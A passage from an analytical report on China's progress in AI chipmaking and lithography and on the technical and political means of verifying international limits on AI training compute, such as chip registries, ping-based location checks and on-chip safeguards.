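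Density depends on more than wire spacing. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to Notebookcheck, that N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, just above the 108 million of N6, a 7-nanometre-class process that TSMC introduced in 2020. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, N+3 is 38 per cent less dense than Intel's 18A. An analyst at the research firm TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, judged N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes and expected serious yield problems.

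SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and it's hard to infer them from a working phone chip. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, three times the illustrative rate used earlier for a mature process, 68 per cent of phone-sized dies of 130 square millimetres would have no defects, compared with 9 per cent of AI dies of 800 square millimetres. Designers can reduce these losses by switching off faulty cores or using smaller dies, but a process can still be good enough for phones long before it is economical for large AI chips.

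SMIC's capacity is also limited. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, may start 7-nanometre production too, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026). SMIC's revenue from all its products reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than a quarter of what TSMC spent on buildings and equipment in the same period.

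### Can China build its own lithography machines?

The Netherlands has not allowed any EUV machine into China since the United States pressed it to block a sale in 2019. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and some of its fabs can still legally buy one model of immersion DUV machine capable of 7-nanometre production. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) explains that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to end those sales.

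Chinese toolmakers do well in etching and deposition but have hardly started in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts domestic output of immersion machines at about five in 2026, with 20 planned for 2027, against ASML's 130 a year. The Chinese machines still depend on Japanese parts. SMIC has tested a 28-nanometre machine from Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of SiCarrier, but fabs prefer ASML's machines, which produce more good wafers, whenever they can get them. Chinese toolmakers therefore lack the factory experience they need to improve.

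China has a prototype EUV machine. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters described it in December 2025, and its builders relied on parts from old ASML machines and on former ASML employees. In October 2026, a start-up called Langdao showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that this source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first high-volume machine used about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. If speed is proportional to power, 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight wafers an hour.

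Low and colleagues forecast China's progress from ASML's history in two ways. First, they measured the 23 years the global industry took to get from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to 5-nanometre production in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on the definition, so at the same pace it would reach 5-nanometre production in 2038 or 2044. Second, they matched China's prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production, which suggests 2037 to 2039 for China. The same two methods give 2032 to 2038 for domestic DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale.

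These dates rest on the experience of one company, ASML. China knows which approaches worked for ASML, can hire its former engineers and has far more state funding than it had. AI may speed up software and simulation, though much of the work is still running wafers and finding out what went wrong. But ASML could rely on world-leading suppliers of lenses and lasers. Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market even for the light-sensitive coatings that DUV machines need, and a delay in any one part would hold up a fully domestic machine.

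### Huawei's chips

Huawei brought forward its chip plans in September 2026. According to *Huawei Connect* (Dong 2026, in Chinese), the 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, with twice the performance of its predecessor. The Ascend 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, each doubling computing power again.

The table compares two of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. The Huawei chips' speeds come from the company's figure for a system of 1,024 Ascend 950s, doubled for the 960DT. The memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

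| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 (2026) | about 980 | 4 TB/s | not known |
| Ascend 960DT (2027) | about 2,000 | 9.6 TB/s | not known |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| Rubin (2026) | 17,500 | 22 TB/s | 2,300 W |

The 960DT is closer to Rubin in memory than in arithmetic, so it should compare better at generating text than at training. It would also match the arithmetic performance of the H200, which the United States now licenses for sale to China, and have twice its memory bandwidth. If Huawei could make enough 960DTs, Chinese buyers would have little reason to buy H200s.

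Huawei's output is uncertain. The company says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its "supernodes", large systems in which many chips work together. Dong reports that these contain Ascend 950s, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as the older 910C. A thousand systems would equal about 500,000 H100s if each had 1,024 Ascend 950s, or about 300,000 if each were the 384-chip system that Huawei built with the 910C. Either figure is 1 to 2 per cent of the 30 million H100-equivalents that the growth scenarios assume buyers worldwide will add in 2026. Huawei also sells chips in smaller systems, so its total is higher. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company has admitted it can't keep up with demand.

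### Using many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The next table compares its 1,024-chip Atlas 950 with one of Nvidia's Rubin racks. The power figure for Huawei assumes that each chip draws as much as an H100.

| | Atlas 950 | Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 | 72 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.26 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4,100 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |
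| Power drawn by the chips | about 720 kW | 166 kW |

Huawei needs 14 times as many chips to get 80 per cent of the arithmetic speed, and on this assumption uses over five times as much electricity per operation. Huawei compares better on memory, since each chip adds its own. Its earlier 384-chip system made a similar trade-off. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the 16-bit speed and twice the memory bandwidth of a 72-chip Blackwell rack, but drew about four times the power.

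More chips also need more connections, many of them too long for copper cable. Huawei's planned Ascend 960 supernode would have needed 48,000 ordinary optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light. Huawei has replaced them with 5,500 larger units placed next to the chips, and says this saves more than 550 kilowatts and doubles the time between failures. That would be enough power to run about 240 Rubin chips, which together have the same 8-bit speed as 2,100 Ascend 960DTs.

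Electricity is still a small part of the cost. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest assumed for the end of 2026, would take about 37,000 Rubin chips or 660,000 Ascend 950s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. The Rubin chips would draw 84 megawatts and the Ascends about 460. At an illustrative 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Ascends' extra electricity would cost $57 million, or about 3 per cent of what the same run would cost on rented H100s.

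The difficulty is getting 660,000 chips and using them efficiently. That is about two-thirds of the chips in Huawei's 1,000 supernodes, even if each supernode has 1,024. Dividing one run among so many chips also makes them spend more of their time exchanging data. A Chinese developer with government support could probably complete one run of this size on domestic chips, but that would leave few for anyone else.

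### Memory is a separate bottleneck

An AI chip from SMIC also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hardly anyone in China can make. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, as new US controls were about to cut off supply. That would be enough for 875,000 chips with eight stacks each, the number Rubin uses. Stockpiles like this can support production for a while, so China may be making more AI chips than its domestic memory supply would allow.

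CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary DRAM, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026. HBM3E is the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans who put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of them said that in tests the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

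At those yields, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same amount of usable memory. It also can't use those wafers for ordinary DRAM, which is scarce and very profitable. CXMT is going ahead with HBM because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere. Some pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels, and Huawei and three other designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent.

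Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that CXMT could start mass production in 2027. Huawei already ships chips with own-brand HBM, but *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) notes that Huawei doesn't disclose who makes the memory and that no Chinese company yet produces HBM in volume. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10 per cent of global revenue, and unlike Chinese lithography firms, it can pay for years of poor yields out of its other sales. Chinese memory may therefore improve sooner than Chinese lithography, though Samsung and its rivals are already selling the next generation, HBM4.

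### Can a better design make up for an older process?

*Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a different way around the controls, using a chip designed only for neural networks and made at 12 nanometres, which SMIC can easily do. The study examines whether such a chip could match Nvidia's 7- and 5-nanometre chips.

The study begins with how much a newer process helps. It divides a program's running time into operations limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays, and works out how much faster each would become:

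**speed-up = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic gain + memory share ÷ memory gain + delay share ÷ delay gain)**

Language models spend 64 per cent of their running time on arithmetic, 26 per cent on moving data to and from memory, and 10 per cent on delays. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many units fit on the die and each runs 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth doesn't change, since the same HBM works with either process. If delays improve with the square root of density, or 2.6-fold, the whole program runs 2.9 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no delays, it would run no more than 3.8 times as fast. Moving from 7 to 3 nanometres makes it 1.45 times as fast. The formula's predictions were close to measurements on real chips for most programs but somewhat too high. For the language model BERT, the predicted gain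 was 2.3 and the measured gain was 2.1.

They then simulated a 12-nanometre design called Galileo. It has simpler cores than a GPU and sends them data before they request it.

| Galileo version | Compared with | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Inference | Training | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 (498 mm²) | A100 | 324 against 312 | 2.5× | 2.2× | 6–7× |
| G5 (830 mm²) | H100, lower-power version | 590 against 756 | 1.4× | 1.1× | 3–4× |

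G7 would have almost the same TPP as the A100 but do more than twice as much work. A limit on peak speed can therefore miss a large gain from better design.

But the result is a weak forecast of Chinese chips. Galileo exists only in simulation, and the test programs are mostly older, smaller models running on a single chip. G5 already fills the largest die that a lithography machine can print, and it performs worse than the H100 at training BERT, where the H100 benefits from 8-bit arithmetic. The study also assumes that the designer can buy as much HBM as it needs, which Chinese companies can't. Designers with access to 3-nanometre processes can also specialise their chips, as Google already does with its TPUs.

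### Does a slower frontier help China catch up?

Controls would become less effective sooner if frontier chipmaking slowed, because a lag of the same number of years would mean a smaller technological gap. When density doubled every two years, a chipmaker eight years behind had a sixteenth of the leader's density. At the pace TSMC has announced for 2025 to 2029, the leader would have only 1.7 times the density of a chipmaker eight years behind. The 1.45-fold gain from 7 to 3 nanometres in *Defying Moore* supports the same conclusion, as does SMIC's success in matching N6 without EUV.

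*SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, cites Chinese industry observers who say the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whatever the United States does, and who expect much greater breakthroughs in the next three years. Huawei plans to reach a density of 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031 by stacking circuits, but it calculates density by dividing the transistors in all the layers by the area of the package. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports SemiAnalysis' calculation that AMD's MI450X would already reach 460 million by that method.

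However, transistor density has become a poor measure of who leads. Rubin is 13 times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit computation, but denser transistors account for a factor of only about three. Nvidia can keep adding silicon and memory to each package after transistors stop shrinking, as long as TSMC and the HBM makers can supply them, but China is weakest in these components.

Huawei's own plans imply that the gap will narrow slowly. Nvidia's Rubin is about 18 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 8-bit arithmetic. If Huawei doubles its chips' performance every year as planned, and Nvidia doubles its own with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and then improves 1.6-fold a year, Nvidia's chips will still be 11 times as fast in 2029. If Nvidia's gains fall to 20 per cent a year after Rubin Ultra, its chips will be six to seven times as fast.

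The gap in volume is harder to close. Suppose Chinese companies make 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, at least twice what Huawei's supernodes contain. To match global purchases in 2030, they would have to increase output 4.5-fold a year under the gradual slowdown, or 3.1-fold a year if global spending stayed flat. Global sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and the suppliers have far better access to chipmaking machines and memory than Chinese companies do.

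Forecasts of when China will remove the lithography bottleneck differ mainly because they describe different achievements:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis (2026) | Fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV | by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues (2026) | Domestic DUV in large-scale 7-nanometre production | 2032–2038 |
| Low and colleagues (2026) | Domestic EUV in large-scale 5-nanometre production | 2037–2044 |
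| Kwon Seok-joon, Sungkyunkwan University (2026) | A "Chinese ASML" | within a decade |
| ASML's chief executive (2024) | China 10 to 15 years behind | 2034–2039, if catching up takes that long |

Patel's date is compatible with the later dates because ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for 13 years before chipmakers used EUV in commercial production. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) is also cautious about China's recent announcements.

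The evidence suggests that China will trail in total computing power until at least the early 2030s, even if individual Chinese chips improve quickly. The limits on what Nvidia may sell to China will probably lose much of their effect earlier, perhaps between 2027 and 2030, if CXMT's yields rise enough for Huawei to make H200-class chips in large numbers. Controls on lithography machines should stay effective longest. The clearest sign that they were failing would be SMIC using many Chinese-made machines to produce chips for sale. Low and colleagues consider this far more informative than another prototype announcement.

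## How could limits on training be verified, and how long would the means take to build?

To check that a developer has kept to a limit, an inspector has to find out where its chips are, how many it has and what they have computed. Engineers can already roughly locate many chips, and a register could count most of them within a few years. Nobody has yet built a system that could prove to a rival government what a large cluster has computed. If chipmakers began designing one into their products now, it would probably not cover most of the world's AI compute until the 2030s.

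### What outsiders can already see

AI chips are easiest to count at the factories. Ansari cites a figure of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and only a few of them make most AI chips. Inspectors could record every AI chip leaving the packaging plants, then subtract the ones they find in data centres to see how many are missing.

The largest data centres are also easy to find. Epoch AI projected that seven sites would each hold more than 500,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and together about an eighth of the world's stock. A site's electricity use gives a rough idea of its computing power. Chips drawing 100 megawatts could provide 140,000 H100-equivalents if they are H100s, or 380,000 if they are Rubins. An inspector who knows the electricity use but not the type of chip can be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

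Electricity use is weak evidence of what kind of work is being done. Weather models and molecular simulations can also run at high power for weeks, and Ansari found no published figures on how often they would cause false alarms.

Large training runs also need fast connections between chips, so one proposal would limit each chip's connections outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second, about a fiftieth of the rate at which an H100 exchanges data with other servers. No chip with this restriction exists. Spreading training over many sites could weaken this restriction and any other limit that applies to single sites.

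Outside observation works much better for the largest runs than for runs near a legal threshold. The largest run assumed for the end of 2026, at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would need 84 megawatts of Rubin chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, would need about 1,800 Rubin chips running 8-bit arithmetic. These would draw about 4 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary industrial sites.

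### Registering chips

A chip registry would give each AI chip an identity and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Governments already account for nuclear material in a similar way. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" for dangerous training. Their proposal combines a registry with checks on buyers and limits built into chips, though they acknowledge that the hardware limits are not ready. The registry needs no scientific advance, but each chip must have an identity that is hard to copy.

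A chip registry would have to be very accurate. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, an error of 1 per cent is 500,000, more than the 325,000 or so that could complete the largest training run assumed for 2026 in 90 days. Starting the registry late would make this accuracy harder to achieve, because inspectors would have to find chips that had already changed hands several times.

Without a registry, many chips can go missing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete the same run. The estimate is uncertain because undetected smuggling has to be inferred from the cases that investigators found. But even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed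 smuggling was taking place, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

### Finding a chip with a ping

The main technical proposal for catching smugglers is ping-based location verification. It works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
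3. The server measures the time this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance.
4. Servers in other places repeat the test, and the chip must lie where all the distances overlap.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds to get a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, or at least 26 through optical fibre, where light travels a third slower. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

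IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only verification would be feasible and relatively cheap. Ansari reports an estimate that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Researchers at CSET compared five kinds of location check, including GPS and video inspections, and judged that only pings and physical inspections were secure and accurate enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and in none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

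Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports the identity and location of its chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That many chips would make up about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute if all were B300s.

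Voltgrid News also reports CSET's view that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Nvidia's tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, and a well-equipped adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

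Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that knowing where a chip is has little value without knowing who uses it. Nvidia's tool is evidence that tracking is feasible at scale. The lack of information about users is a serious limitation, though, because a chip that has never left Singapore can still train a model for a customer in China. Location checks help enforce export rules, but they are much less useful for enforcing the new US limit on rented compute and almost useless for enforcing a limit on training.

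### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion to prohibited countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the effort had become more urgent a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

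In July, senators planned to add the Act to the annual defence bill along with two other bills on chips for China, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Congress had not passed the Act by the end of November.

The Act would not necessarily lead to pings. The version that the House committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and lets it choose from about four kinds of mechanism, including periodic inspections (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to move chips back. She is right that the word "periodic" doesn't require surprise visits, but the department could still insist on them.

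The mechanism also has to be feasible on the day the Act becomes law. This protects chipmakers from impossible demands but means the main requirement won't push them to develop better mechanisms.

The industry disputes that even current methods would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia decided a few weeks later to require its own tool, which makes Foster's account more believable.

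Even a strict version would apply only to exported chips. Most of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States, so a treaty that limited training everywhere would need other ways to check most of the world's chips.

### Proving what a chip has computed

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also guess what kind of work the chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on data from a supercomputer at MIT. But if only one job in 100 is a training run, and a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about every kind of job, about five out of six alarms will be false. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work.

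In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself:

1. During training, software on the chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters.
2. The chip calculates a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. It stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and collect their hashes.
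4. The developer hands over a record of the training run, including the data and the snapshots. The inspector checks that the snapshots match the hashes.
5. The inspector repeats short stretches of the training to confirm that each snapshot really leads to the next.

Repeating only a few stretches of the training saves most of the computation. To protect trade secrets, Shavit suggested doing this on a cluster that both sides trust. He rejected zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a statement without revealing the information behind it, because they would take far too much computation. He also left an important part of the scheme to future research, a record that is efficient to check and provably impossible to fake.

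The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on the share that took part in the run, not on the total number. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that took part, they need to sample about 2.3 divided by that share. The table assumes that inspectors can sample registered chips from anywhere in the world, that all the chips are equally fast, and that each keeps its records long enough. The 2030 figures are based on the gradual slowdown, the middle of the three growth scenarios.

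| Run they want to find | Chips to sample, end of 2026 | Chips to sample, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,000 | 110,000 |
| Largest run at the time | 350 | 70 |

The largest runs get easier to find because they use a growing share of the stock, but a run of fixed size gets harder to find and would take about 16 times as many inspections in 2030. A treaty that limited only the largest runs would therefore be much easier to verify than one that kept a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

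Inspectors also have to rule out undeclared training, which they can do by comparing the total work a site has reported with what its chips could have done. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in November 2026, could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If the records left 1 per cent of that unexplained, those 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be almost enough for an undeclared run at the American thresholds.

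### Building the inspector into the chip

A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a small "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure to monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. The processor could count operations, keep signed records of training, or block work that broke an agreed rule. Opening the enclosure would erase the device's secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

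Other designs put the safeguard in the AI chip itself. One would spread 10,000 security blocks across the die, and each block would stop part of the chip if it didn't regularly receive a valid licence. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use up to about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100. The cheapest option is to use the counters that already track operations on the H100, but engineers made these for debugging, and Ansari considers them the easiest to tamper with.

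Nvidia's chips also have a secure mode that can sign a statement about the software running on them. The versions Ansari examined could not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run, so he judges the mode suitable only for small checks on one chip at a time.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives his ratings for the most relevant mechanisms.

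| Mechanism | What it can establish | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Where chips are and how many | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | How many chips each customer uses | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much a site can compute | Usable now |
| Chip registry | How many chips exist and who owns them | Needs engineering |
| Ping-based location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering |
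| Shavit's training records | What a cluster trained | Needs research |
| Operation counters, flexHEG | How much a chip computed and whether it kept to the rules | Needs research |
| Training that starts only if several governments approve | Prevents a run instead of checking it | Speculative |

The methods that are ready locate and count chips. A treaty limiting training would depend mostly on methods that still need research. The ratings come from one author's reading of the literature, not from tests of the devices, but he chose the more cautious rating wherever his sources disagreed.

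### How long would a new safeguard take to spread?

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. The time they take to spread depends heavily on how fast the stock of chips grows.

Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year, nobody retires any chips, and every chip sold from a certain date has the safeguard. After T years, the chips without it are simply the stock that existed on that date, and the total has grown by a factor of gᵀ. So:

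**share of computing power with the safeguard = 1 − 1 ÷ gᵀ**

After two years, 84 per cent of the stock will have the safeguard if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, but only 41 per cent if it grows 30 per cent a year. The share reaches 90 per cent when the stock has grown tenfold since the safeguard was introduced, which takes 2.5 years at the faster rate and 8.8 years at the slower one. The four-year estimate fits growth of about 1.8-fold a year.

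Owners eventually retire chips, which speeds up the change. There is little data on how long AI chips last, because most are less than two years old. The table shows how long a safeguard would take to reach 90 per cent of the stock if every chip had the same working life and sales had been growing steadily for longer than that working life.

| Growth of the stock per year | Retired after 4 years | After 6 years | After 10 years | Never |
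|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.3 years | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5× | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 1.3× | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 8.8 |

The lifetime of a chip hardly matters when growth is fast, because old chips are a tiny part of the total, but it matters more than anything else when growth is slow. Slow growth tends to keep chips in use longer, since owners have less reason to replace them if the new ones aren't much better. The rise in chip rents during 2026 also made it more profitable to keep old chips running.

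If an owner sells a retired chip to someone who wants to avoid inspection, the chip leaves the official stock but remains just as useful for secret training. The shorter times in the table therefore apply to a treaty only if owners must destroy retired chips or prove where they went.

### Fast growth against slow growth

The next table adds the development time, starting from the end of 2026. It assumes that no chips are retired and that growth after 2035 continues at the same rate. Figures for the largest training run are relative to the largest at the end of 2026.

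| Scenario | 90% coverage if sales start in mid-2028 | Largest run by then | 90% coverage if sales start at the end of 2030 | Largest run by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | End of 2030 | 256× | Mid-2033 | 2,500× |
| Gradual slowdown | Mid-2032 | 140× | Late 2036 | 800× |
| Flat spending | Early 2035 | 23× | Mid-2038 | 60× |

With fast growth, the safeguard comes into wide use four years sooner than with flat spending, but training runs are about ten times as large by then. Governments could therefore check training runs sooner, but only after AI had advanced further. If spending stays flat, governments have more time to negotiate and test the equipment, but older chips make up a large part of the stock until well into the 2030s. With flat spending, retiring chips after six years would bring wide use forward by about two years, to early 2033. With fast growth, it would hardly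 change the date.

Delays in development postpone coverage in every scenario. Starting sales two and a half years later delays coverage by two and a half years if the trend continues, and by more than four if growth slows gradually, because the later chips enter a slower-growing market. So if growth is likely to slow, getting a basic safeguard into chips while sales are still growing quickly is better than waiting for a perfect one. Ansari also argues for acting early because the scheme is easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all the chips. China's difficulties with lithography suggest that this concentration will last into the 2030s.

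Covering 90 per cent of the stock may not be enough. If sales start in mid-2028, the remaining 10 per cent would be between 115 million and 200 million H100-equivalents, at least twice the world's stock at the end of 2026. Even 115 million could complete hundreds of runs of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at once. High coverage makes it unlikely that anyone could secretly match the frontier, but it can't rule out a secret run of a size that is dangerous today.

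### What to do about the older chips

The quickest way to verify limits on training is to use security features that chips already have. Buyers acquired about 86 per cent of the late-2026 stock of chips in the previous two years, when Nvidia was selling Blackwell. Many of those chips are older Nvidia models or come from other designers, so the share that can produce signed location reports is smaller, but it is probably large enough to be useful. A software update for these chips could take effect years before a new hardware design.

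Inspectors would have to visit chips that can't be updated. 86 known sites held 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Inspecting each site every three months would take 344 visits a year. Covering most of the rest would be harder because it is spread over smaller sites, many of which nobody has listed.

The flexHEG proposal combines both approaches. In *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body register factories, data centres and any AI chips without a guarantee processor, so that no one could quietly collect enough old chips for a large cluster. They expect consumer graphics cards could be exempt. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would remain, because the most powerful models need far more.

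### Objections on security, cost and sovereignty

A chip's owner can spend as long as they like attacking it. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a widely used system for protecting programs from a computer's owner, and a government has more resources than they do. Ansari replies that verification equipment needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, but not unbreakable. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras on nuclear material in this way. Tamper evidence works only if inspectors can later examine the chip, so it doesn't help with chips that have disappeared.

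A manufacturer could also sabotage the safeguard before the chip is sold. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance would rise to 84 per cent if 1,800 were compromised, which is enough Rubin-class chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But someone trying to steal a powerful model may need only one compromised device, and random testing would almost certainly miss it.

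Nvidia objects that safeguards could make chips less secure, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill cannot be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. This answers the objection to the Act, which is only about locating chips, but not the objection to flexHEGs and licence systems, some of which are meant to stop chips from working.

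Cost is a weaker objection. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, a guarantee processor adds 5 per cent to a chip's cost, or 10 per cent with duplicate parts. At the long-run pace of improvement in price-performance, a 10 per cent increase would cancel about four months of progress. The effect on speed is more uncertain. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor, and moving data is already the hardest part for AI chips.

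Sovereignty may be the most difficult problem. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and armed forces on AI will not want a foreign government to be able to switch off its chips or see what they are doing. It may also suspect a hidden weakness in any design it did not make. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. Every output would have to pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed, so neither bloc could use a backdoor without the other's help. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, and either could shut the device down by causing a disagreement.

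Governments could avoid much of this by agreeing only to verify compliance. The chips would record their activity but be unable to halt a training run, and a country that found a violation would respond with sanctions or other ordinary measures. Such a treaty would be easier to accept, but it would reveal a forbidden run only after it had begun, and perhaps after it had finished. At 40 per cent utilisation, the largest data centre of November 2026 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day, so quarterly inspections would come far too late to stop one.
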